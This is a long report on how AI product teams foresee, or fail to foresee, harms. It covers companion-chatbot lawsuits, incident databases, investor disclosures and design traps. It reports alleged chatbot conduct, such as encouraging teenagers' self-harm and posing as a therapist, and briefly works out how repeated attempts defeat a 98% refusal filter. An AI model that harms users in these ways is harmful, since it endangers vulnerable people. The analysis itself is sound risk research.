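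The team should also check whether full memory is worth +4 to pupils. If it is worth less than about +3.4, the topic record would also have the highest average. The team could give pupils rough prototypes of all three versions and see whether remembering whole conversations leads to better explanations than remembering only a list of topics. Before signing a contract, a school should add a fourth option that the company has little reason to suggest, such as spending the same money on the school's homework club.

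On these scores, the team should develop the topic record, leave it off until a pupil turns it on, and drop full memory, because its benefit is doubtful and the harm from a leaked conversation would be hard to reverse. Without full memory, the companion can still direct a distressed pupil to a helpline during a conversation, but it would miss a pattern of distress over several nights.

A dropped idea may come back. Chappidi and Singh found that organisations often brought suspended systems back, sometimes in another city or with one feature removed, and they recommend writing down the conditions for reconsidering an abandoned project. For full memory, the team might require both a trial showing a clear gain in learning and a reliable way to keep classmates' secrets out of storage. A manager who wants to revive the idea because a competitor has launched something similar would have to meet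 those conditions first.

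## What happens to warnings raised before a product is built?

Conditions for reviving a dropped idea help only if somebody has the power to enforce them. After a product does harm, its makers often say that nobody could have foreseen it. That may be true, but there are two other possible explanations, and each needs a different remedy.

Suppose pupils become dependent on the study companion. The team may never have thought of dependence, which is a failure of foresight. A designer may have raised it in the second week but been unable to change the plan or reach anyone who could, which is a failure of authority. Or the director may have read her warning, understood it and launched anyway because a competitor was about to. Better scenarios and incident searches would have helped only in the first case. In the second, the designer needed a right to be heard by whoever decides. In the third,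 stopping the director would have required a law or some other consequence that made launching less attractive.

Going ahead can be reasonable, since the director may have had good reasons to think the harm unlikely. But an outsider will struggle to tell these three situations apart unless someone wrote down the warning and the reply to it.

### What practitioners say stops them

Ignorance of ethical problems is becoming a weaker explanation for why warnings go unheeded. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It finds that awareness of ethical problems has grown since 2019, responsible AI work has become more routine, and more companies use toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still lack training, support from their organisations, and tools that suit their product or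 stage of work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the research describes obstacles well but gives little evidence about which of them matters most.

In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners in various roles and industries describe workplaces that put pace, scale and measurable results ahead of ethical reflection. The paper suggests that deadlines and targets also narrow people's moral reasoning. If so, a worried engineer under pressure may not only keep quiet about a problem but eventually stop noticing it.

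The professionals who tried Jung and colleagues' selection process described the same pressure at the ideation stage. Some from start-ups said they had to produce a first working version within days, and ideas that would take longer were ignored. The few who normally helped to choose new products said board members or investors often overrode the final choice in favour of ambitious, high-risk ideas that followed the market. Staff then complained to each other without effect.

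This is only indirect evidence about ethical warnings, because the concerns that executives dismissed were mainly about whether a system could work. The executives believed enough effort would solve any technical problem. Still, a board that won't listen to warnings that a system can't be built seems unlikely to listen to warnings that it might hurt someone.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders, with little independent power to stop anything, although engineers and ethicists often see them as the people who decide. The managers could review their own team's work or protect personal data without asking anyone, but they needed their superiors' support to commission an audit or delay a release. Many were also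 unsure what responsible AI required of them, or assumed that somebody else was responsible for it.

In a survey of managers, some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed to them or the organisation had principles. If that figure is an odds ratio, as is usual in such analyses, it could mean a rise from 10% of managers following a practice to about 61%. That would still be a large difference, but the survey cannot show that leadership caused it, because careful managers may also choose careful employers.

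Ethics work can also fail because it is separate from the team's daily work. According to Jung and colleagues, organisations resist responsible AI methods partly because the methods seem not to fit existing ways of working. For example, one person might maintain the study companion's list of harms in a document, while the engineers work from a task board. The team would then probably drop the hint rule in the first busy month, unless it had made the rule a test that every release must pass.

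Formal ethics structures do not guarantee authority either. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations that all had public commitments, governance frameworks and ethics initiatives. None openly rejected its principles, but the people responsible for ethical oversight had limited power to change strategic decisions under pressure. Four cases cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that an outsider learns little from the existence of an ethics board and would learn more by asking what it has delayed.

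Sometimes decision-makers knowingly lower a standard. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes a meeting at which Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, suggested that a score of 80 or 85% on the company's fairness measure, rather than 99%, might be enough to release a product. Products still had to score 100% in some categories, such as child safety. The fairness reviewers had identified the risk, and the company was deciding how much of it to accept.

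A company that goes ahead despite a warning may never have to explain itself. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with a recorded response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer. Editors began recording responses only in 2023, but even among incidents added since then, only 5.8% have one. Knowing who was responsible did not reliably lead to more accountability. The database relies on news reports and will have missed some responses, but they are rare enough to suggest that public embarrassment is a weak deterrent.

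### Companion chatbots: what people knew beforehand

Companion chatbots simulate a friend, partner or fictional character. By July 2025, 72% of American teenagers had tried one, according to a Common Sense Media study cited in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). The best-documented case of alleged harm concerns Character.AI, which grew out of a chatbot that Google had declined to release.

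The idea that people become attached to conversational programs is much older than the company. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which lists 21 risks. They warned that people might treat a humanlike chatbot as a person, rely on it too much and reveal private thoughts that someone could use to manipulate them. They did not predict a suicide or a teenager's romance with a fictional character.

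Google's own chatbot had begun some years earlier as a side project of the engineer Daniel De Freitas, and another engineer, Noam Shazeer, joined later. Fox Business, in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, reports that the team wanted to release the chatbot, first called Meena and later LaMDA, at least in a limited form. A former product manager said that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google said the chatbot had been through many reviews, which had prevented a wider release for various reasons.

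De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI that November. Shazeer later said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". They also co-wrote Google's *LaMDA* paper, published in January 2022, which warned that people might attribute a personality to such systems and that someone could use them to deceive or manipulate. Character.AI opened to the public later that year. By March 2023, investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars, although it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

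A more specific warning came in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, goes further than the 2021 paper. It has separate chapters on humanlike design and on which relationships between people and assistants are appropriate. The risks it discusses include direct emotional harm, lost opportunities for personal growth, and companies exploiting users' emotional dependence. But it appeared in April 2024, about a year and a half after Character.AI's release, so it was an early warning only for later products.

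### Companion chatbots: what families and states allege

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), his mother told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots had drawn him into a sexual and romantic relationship, and that one had presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist. She said the platform had no way to alert an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts. She also cited podcasts in which Noam Shazeer, the company's co-founder, said he wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

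Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge dismissed one claim but let most of the others proceed, including the wrongful death claim (Bloomberg Government, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*). At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the claims could succeed, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the evidence was not tested at trial.

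| Matter | What somebody alleges or announced | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Setzer's death | Chatbots exploited him emotionally and sexually and encouraged his suicide | Settled, with no admission of liability in the court filings |
| Other families' lawsuits | Chatbots contributed to suicides and psychological harm, including by encouraging a 17-year-old to hurt himself | Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of them at the same time |
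| Google's role | The founders developed the underlying technology while at Google | Google says it played no part in developing Character.AI's products |
| Kentucky's lawsuit | In 2025, chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to harm themselves | Unproven; the state filed its full complaint in October 2026 |
| Limits on minors | The company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s | 40 attorneys general call its limits on minors incomplete |

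The Kentucky filing quotes conversations, but Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, notes that it is unclear how users came to have them. A person testing a chatbot's limits may provoke replies that an ordinary user would rarely see. Transcripts can show that the product could produce such replies, but not how often it did or how they affected anyone.

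Lawyers for the families worried that suddenly ending the chats could hurt teenagers who had become attached to the characters. The company was trying to undo a dependence that its product may have helped create.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale, noting that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). Rijo (2026) then reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard sale contract contained none of the states' nine conditions.

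Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In its 2 December statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai promises that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. The buyer will receive other users' chat histories. The statement includes no separate promise about conversations that adult users had as children, though someone who confided in a chatbot at 15 in 2023 would be about 18 now. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. The Envisioning Card "Changing Hands" would have prompted a team to consider such a sale before storing any conversations.

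### Which failure was it?

Published research and Google's refusal show that some people had considered the dangers of humanlike chatbots, but not that anyone foresaw this particular harm. Google reportedly refused because of concerns about safety and fairness, which could have meant offensive or false statements. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler, had worried some Google employees. A reviewer who feared a similar incident might not have considered the risk to a lonely 14-year-old.

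Google's reviewers had the authority to block a release, but they could not stop two engineers from leaving and building something similar. In 2024, Google rehired both engineers and licensed their start-up's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. One company's refusal may therefore do little for the public when others can build the same thing, although it does keep that company from doing the harm itself.

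Garcia told the Senate that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing". The founders clearly knew the general risk, since they had put their names to a description of it. Internal documents and a trial might have shown what they knew about danger to children, and when, but the settlement makes it less likely that the public will find out.

OpenAI faces similar allegations about ChatGPT. In January 2026 it was defending lawsuits, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family says the chatbot acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product was responsible.

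### What do law and standards require, and when?

The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and education. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

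The Act originally set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Either way, the assessment comes too late for the ideation stage, because the organisation using the finished product carries it out. A state school might have to assess the study companion if the chatbot evaluates what pupils have learnt and uses the results to steer their teaching. The duty might not cover a companion that only explains chemistry, or a typical entertainment chatbot that people use at home.

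Developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to manage risks throughout the system's life, partly through design. But the Act generally does not apply to research and development before a product reaches the market, so a team cannot be fined for careless brainstorming. A sensible team will still plan for the rules before then.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | When it applies | Does it reach the ideation stage? |
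|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rights assessment | Yes, for certain users of high-risk systems | Before first use | No |
| AI Act, risk management | Yes, for developers of high-risk systems | Throughout the system's life | Only indirectly |
| EU data protection law | Yes, for whoever decides how to use personal data | From the choice of how to process the data | Partly |
| IEEE 7000 | No | From the exploration of a concept | Yes |
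| ISO/IEC 42005 | No | At any stage, including the start | Yes, if the organisation chooses |

European data protection law comes closest to imposing a legal duty at the ideation stage. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to build in safeguards both when they decide how to process personal data and while they process it. Choosing between full memory and a topic record is arguably such a decision. But the law focuses on personal data, so it would do little for tutors who lose work.

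IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021, resembles value-sensitive design. An organisation using it explores how people would use a proposed system, asks stakeholders about their values, ranks those values and turns them into requirements it can trace through the design. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on how and when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society. Companies can apply both standards to a product idea, but doing so is voluntary. Both also leave the company to decide whether to build the product, so they help most when it would otherwise fail to foresee a harm.

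Some newer laws address companion chatbots directly. Since January 2026, California has required their operators to maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be children to take breaks. These duties apply to a running product, but a team that knows about them beforehand has a reason to raise the subject of distressed teenagers at its first meeting, and a manager will find it harder to dismiss.

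### Did an early warning ever stop a product?

In a few documented cases, companies have turned down AI projects before building them. In *Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021), the Reuters journalists Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported that Google's cloud business had considered building AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. After weeks of internal discussion in 2020, it rejected the idea because the system might repeat biases about race and gender. They also reported that IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system.

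The lending case is the clearest example at the ideation stage, since Google rejected a proposal rather than a finished system. But the accounts come largely from the companies, which had an incentive to appear careful. Nobody can check whether the lending system would have been biased, or whether the client bought one elsewhere.

Google's refusal to release its chatbot is better documented, because a former employee, unnamed insiders and the company all described it. That warning came after engineers had built a working prototype, and in February 2023 Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, based partly on the same technology. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in full later that year. In both cases the warning delayed the release, which has some value if a company uses the time to make the product safer.

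Such cases cannot show how often early analysis works. Companies seldom announce the ideas they drop, so successes are rarely recorded, while failures are reported in the news. Companies also have several reasons for dropping an idea, and they may cite concerns about bias because that sounds better than admitting the product would have lost money.

The study companion's team could keep a better record of warnings with little effort. Before it picks an idea, it could name one person outside sales who may halt the project, and require the director to answer every serious warning in writing. A determined director could still go ahead, but the designer who warned about dependence in the second week would have a written answer to challenge, and nobody could later claim that the subject had never come up.

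## How many of the harms that occurred had been foreseen?

Nobody knows how many of the harms had been foreseen, because no published study appears to have recorded the harms that teams predicted for their product ideas and compared them with the harms that occurred after release.

Such a study would have to report both the share of harms that were foreseen and the share of predictions that came true. Suppose the study companion's team predicts 40 harms at the ideation stage. Three years after release, 12 harms have occurred, and 8 of them were on the list. The team foresaw two-thirds of the harms (8 of 12), but only a fifth of its predictions came true (8 of 40). A longer list would tend to raise the first figure and lower the second.

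In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021), the founders of value-sensitive design list "what are the impacts?" among the questions still to answer. They explain that early projects, including the one on browser cookies, only had to show that designers could build a value into a technology at all. They also want a collection of failed projects as well as successful ones, because case studies in design research typically show only successes. Without the failures, nobody can work out how often the method misses a harm.

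Studies of newer tools don't provide this evidence either. In the Farsight study, Wang and colleagues lacked the time and resources even to ask experts in each product's field, or people the products might affect, to rate the harms.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Two groups of researchers have compared recorded incidents with warnings written for other purposes, in AI model documentation and in reports to investors.

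### What developers and researchers warned about

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), by some of the researchers behind RiskRAG, compares three lists of risks and harms. The first list is developers' warnings, with 2,863 distinct risks taken from the same collection of Hugging Face model cards. The second is researchers' warnings, with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 43 academic and industry frameworks. The third is harms that had occurred, with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

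GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. When the researchers tested it on risks that people had already sorted, it chose the same category 83% of the time. The table combines two of the categories, bias and technical failure. The developers' column counts all 37,401 mentions of risks in the cards, including repeats.

| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' warnings | Recorded incidents |
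|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about what they could see in their own models. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of their warnings but 27% of the incidents, and technical failures made up 37% of their warnings but 24% of the incidents. Researchers gave much more attention to society, human agency and privacy, which together made up 37% of their warnings but 14% of the incidents.

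Developers' warnings fall furthest short on malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents, including one in which criminals used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Rao and colleagues conclude that both researchers and developers tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. That is fair to developers on malicious use, but too harsh on researchers, who devoted 17% of their warnings to it. Developers also came fairly close on misinformation.

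These percentages measure how much attention each kind of harm received, which is different from whether anyone foresaw it. One clear warning about deepfake fraud means someone foresaw it, but if criminals then commit that fraud 200 times, it will make up a much larger share of the incidents than of the warnings. The researchers also did not check whether each warning came before the harm. A developer who wrote about biased image searches in 2024 may have learned of the problem from the news.

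Many of the warnings were too vague to count as predictions. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". That could lead to fraud or a dozen other harms, and the warning doesn't specify who might be hurt or how. Rao and colleagues want every stated risk to include the situation in which harm might occur. For the study companion, a warning that "pupils may misuse the chatbot" would be nearly useless, but the team could design against "a pupil posts a screenshot of a conversation about a named classmate" and later check whether it had happened.

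A product team should also have an advantage over the developers in this study. Model cards describe general-purpose components, often before anyone has decided what to build with them. The study companion's team knows that its users are teenagers, that schools will pay, and that pupils will talk about each other.

Overreliance is the most relevant category for the companion, and the hardest to interpret. Its share of the harms researchers mentioned is more than three times its share of the incidents. Rao and colleagues think the researchers are looking ahead, because harms that develop slowly are less likely to reach the news. They may be right, but the figures would look the same if researchers were worrying too much.

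### What companies told investors

Reports to investors are dated, so they show what a company had disclosed before an incident. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with incidents involving AI systems that the companies had provided or used.

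The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used a language model to sort both into the MIT repository's more detailed set of 24 risk types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a person's (kappa 0.92). For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident.

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for about 45% of these incidents. They disclosed it both before and after the incident in 845 cases (44.5%), only before in seven, only after in 99 (5.2%), and neither before nor after in 950 (50%).

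In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet had not disclosed a matching risk and did not do so afterwards.

Companies disclosed the type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on the system, but for only 2% of harms to society's information, democracy or distribution of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. Someone injured in a crash can sue the carmaker, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a legal claim.

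The share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For system failures, it fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For harms to society, it fell only slightly, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

Companies seem to have started writing about AI risks at about the same time, whatever had happened to their own products, which may explain what looks like a large improvement in foresight. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. About 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company within the previous year.

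Much of what the companies disclosed was general. The researchers had two language models check 94 incidents whose type of risk the company had disclosed both before and after the incident. In 89 of them, each model found a passage that described the kind of harm that occurred. But one model classed 43 of those passages as general remarks about the company's AI as a whole or about some other system. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk that Bing Chat would invent facts in long conversations. The statement was true but would hardly have helped anyone prevent the problem.

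The share with no disclosure depends on how closely a warning has to match. Using seven broad categories instead of 24 types lowered the share from 50% to 42%, and accepting a mention of any AI harm lowered it to 26%. Requiring the company to describe the kind of product involved would raise it well above half.

### The shuffling test

A company that discloses many types of risk will match many incidents by chance. System failures may also have happened mostly at companies that disclosed a lot, while harms to society happened at companies that disclosed little. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by randomly swapping the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, 1,000 times.

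Suppose a company has four incidents in one year, two system failures and two cases of damage to public information. Its filing discloses only the risk of system failure, so it matches both failures and neither of the other incidents. If we randomly swap the risk types among the four incidents, each has an even chance of receiving the disclosed type. Over many swaps, the match rate averages 50% for both the original failures and the other two incidents. The gap disappears because swapping removes the link between the kind of harm and the disclosure, while the company and year stay the same.

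| Incidents | Risk type disclosed beforehand | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 45% |
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Harms to information, democracy or the distribution of power | 1% | 29% |

In the real data, shuffling reduced the gap between the two kinds of harm from 61 percentage points to 25. Those 25 points reflect differences between companies and years. Tesla, for instance, warned investors early about crashes involving its driver-assistance features and had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 93% of its incidents. The other 36 points depend on the kind of harm. Among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, the gap was still 52 points.

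Shuffling the labels could hardly have changed the 45% in the top row, so the unchanged figure doesn't show that companies did no better than chance overall. In the example, two of the four incidents match the filing however the labels are shuffled.

### Disclosure and foresight

Designers may have foreseen much more than their companies told investors in filings. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely did not disclose the risks of overreliance on their chatbots. But the 2021 warning about humanlike chatbots came from DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, so someone at Alphabet had thought of the problem.

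A company may also leave a harm out of its risk disclosures because the harm is too small to affect the share price. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type for only 8 of 150 incidents in which its AI systems injured workers or failed users, and Apple for 12 of 72. The researchers suggest that one such incident may not matter to investors in a company of that size. Disclosures can also overstate what designers foresaw, because a lawyer can add a paragraph about AI that no designer has read.

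The sample is also narrow. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and 6,771 of the original 9,001 involved no company that files with the commission. The researchers had to exclude OpenAI, although they linked it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. A start-up selling a study companion to schools would probably be missing too.

### What incident databases leave out

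Both comparisons treat incident databases as a record of what went wrong, but these databases are much more likely to include some harms than others. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the two databases they used define an incident as a single event, and one of them, AIAAIC, specifies a "sudden" event. A harm that builds up over months doesn't fit these definitions. In the scenario about Leila's class, nobody could name the day she and Hannah stopped ringing each other, so their loss would never be recorded as an incident.

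News coverage also distorts the databases. Deepfakes of famous people make good stories, so they may be overrepresented. Pupils and employees who use AI against the rules try to hide it, and companies have little reason to publish the faults they find during testing. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases contain too many incidents involving large, English-speaking companies.

These omissions can change who appears to be harmed. In the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues studied, generative AI mostly harmed people who had not used it, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. They also note that addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking may mostly affect users and are unlikely to appear in the databases. The study companion's team therefore can't conclude from the databases that its users are safer than everyone else.

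*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats a trend calculated from an incident database as a lower bound on harm. This is sensible for counting harms, but not for estimating the share that people foresaw, because missing harms could raise or lower that share. Suppose a database contains 100 harms, 50 of them foreseen, and misses another 100. If people had foreseen 80 of the missing harms, the true share would be 65%. If they had foreseen only 10, it would be 30%. Slow harms such as dependence are prominent in researchers' warnings, which suggests a share closer to the higher figure. But people don't look for harms they haven't thought of, so the number of those harms is unknown.

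### Incidents involving children

The same problem affects the evidence closest to the study companion. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 86% came from an OECD monitor that gathers news reports automatically.

The largest group, with 475 incidents, concerned children's dignity and how AI depicted them. It included 316 cases of sexualisation, such as fake nude images of classmates, and 131 of sexual exploitation. Another 409 incidents involved psychological harm, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

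The researchers also chose one main cause for each incident. They attributed 196 incidents (15%) to a technical failure of the model, 779 (59%) to the product's design, deployment or governance, and 297 (22%) to misuse. Most of the remaining incidents involved leaks of private information.

Choosing one cause for an incident could be difficult. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure, but they note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. They agreed only moderately on causes (an alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect) and call these findings provisional.

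Even so, a team that tested only its language model would probably miss most of these problems. Someone could imagine many of them, such as a pupil using an image tool against a classmate, from a one-page product description. The study does not show how often anyone did, because it did not include a search for earlier warnings.

Dependence is in the data but hard to see. The researchers attributed 146 incidents mainly to overreliance or a misleadingly humanlike design. They coded the death of Sewell Setzer as a loss of life, so his months of attachment to a chatbot appear only under the incident's cause, not as a harm. If he had become just as attached but lived, there might have been no lawsuit or news story, and so no incident recorded.

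For this reason, Jiao and colleagues expect their data to undercount dependence, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems. Their sources also rely mostly on English-language reports, and every account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or company rather than directly from a child.

The study companion's team should therefore be careful with the counts. There are four times as many incidents of sexualisation as of compulsive use (316 against 79), but this does not mean that compulsive use is a quarter as common. Compulsive use can be harder to notice, since a pupil who talks to a chatbot until two every morning may only seem tired, while one fake image can bring the police to a school.

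### What older forecasts got right

AI products are too recent to show how well people predict effects over several decades, but older technologies offer some evidence. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, studied who had foreseen the social effects of the telephone and what methods they had used. *The Folly of Technological Solutionism* (Prusak, 2013) describes Pool's book on the hopes and predictions people had in the early twentieth century, when it seemed that everyone would soon have a telephone.

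Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that about 80% of 1967 forecasts about computers and communication proved correct, compared with fewer than half in all other fields. He attributes the difference to steady trends. Computing and communication equipment was already visibly becoming more capable and cheaper in 1967, and it continued to do so.

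That impressive record is for forecasts of technical innovations. Predicting how people will use an invention, and how it will affect them, is a different task. In 2018 the historian Jill Lepore reviewed predictions about that year that experts had made in 1968. According to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), she concluded that most of the machines they expected had been invented, but most of those machines had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". This is one historian's overall judgement, not a count of correct and incorrect predictions.

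One of the forecasters, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly expected people to send pictures and text, and to operate distant computers, on a scale approaching that of the telephone. But he wrote, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

Forecasters can also underestimate how widely people will use something. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives computers and wireless telephones as examples of technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters. This matters for harm analysis because some harms depend on how many people use a product. If the study companion's team expects to reach a few pupils in each class, it may correctly predict wrong answers, copied homework and leaked conversations. But it would have no reason to think of Omar, who stops putting up his hand only because nearly everyone else has the companion.

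## Why are downstream effects missed, and what would catch them?

Omar falls silent because of what his classmates and teacher do, so no test of the study companion itself would reveal the harm to him. Teams miss downstream effects for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Failures of imagination

In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asked researchers to describe possible misuse of their work and what would happen if it failed. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) examined 35 of the accepted papers in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. They suggest that AI researchers mostly suffer from what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called a failure of imagination, in which people's picture of the future is too limited to include what actually happens. Clarke distinguished this from a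 failure of nerve, which keeps people from believing that something new is possible.

Many of the researchers narrowed the question until it was easy to answer. They counted benefits to companies and governments, and thought of harm only as war or mass disaster. Some wrote that theoretical work could have only theoretical effects. One paper conceded that its method might fail and confuse engineers, but ruled out any "negative ethical or societal consequences". Others left the responsibility to whoever used their methods later. A few papers did better, including one that considered the crowdworkers who label data by hand.

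Boyarskaya and colleagues did not report how common each pattern was or compare the statements with later harms. But their examples show how an intelligent person can write about impact and foresee almost nothing. A team that defines harm as a wrong answer will list many possible errors but no other kinds of harm.

### Drawing the boundary too tightly

Computer scientists learn to treat a component as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore everything else. This habit, called abstraction, makes large programs manageable. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that abstraction fails for fairness because fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace, not of the software used there. They describe five traps that designers can fall into.

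| Trap | The mistake | How the study companion's team might make it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out people and institutions that help produce the outcome | It tests the hints but not what teachers do with the homework |
| Portability | Moving a system into a setting where its assumptions no longer hold | It sells a product designed for 16-year-olds to a primary school |
| Formalism | Treating a mathematical definition as the whole of a social idea | It calls the companion fair because error rates are equal, though pupils cannot challenge a report about them |
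| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people and their values change in response | It assumes that teachers will go on teaching as before |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer involves technology | It never considers a homework club |

Their main example is software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Suppose it recommends release for 60% of white and 60% of Black defendants, so it passes a test of equal treatment. If judges overrule one in ten of those recommendations for white defendants and three in ten for Black defendants, the courts release 54% of white defendants and 42% of Black defendants, even though the software still passes the test.

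de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace such problems through four levels: the algorithm, daily operations, the organisation, and the surrounding institutions. A job recommender might show someone too few suitable vacancies. She asks a caseworker why, and the caseworker cannot explain the software. Complaints pile up, and employers hear from fewer qualified people. Staff at each level may see only a small problem of their own. The researchers applied their framework to the tender for a public employment recommender, so they show how harm could spread through such a service and not that it did.

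### People adapt, and some of them cheat

Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it, and they may behave differently after seeing hundreds of scores. People also use new technology in existing disputes. Selbst and colleagues describe two similar hospitals where radiologists and technicians struggled over who could run the new CT scanners and interpret the results. Similarly, a head teacher could use the study companion's list of difficult topics, which the team made for pupils, to decide which teachers are weak.

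People sometimes adapt to a safeguard. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes how ride-sharing platforms changed what drivers could see about a passenger's request. Researchers then no longer found the earlier discrimination when drivers accepted rides, but they found it when drivers cancelled them afterwards. A review that checked only acceptances would have missed the discrimination in cancellations and counted the change as a success.

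Deliberate misuse is harder to test for because a person who wants a bad result keeps trying. If the companion refuses 98% of requests for a cruel poem about a classmate, and each attempt is independent, a pupil who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the safeguard works.

### A product that does not stay the same

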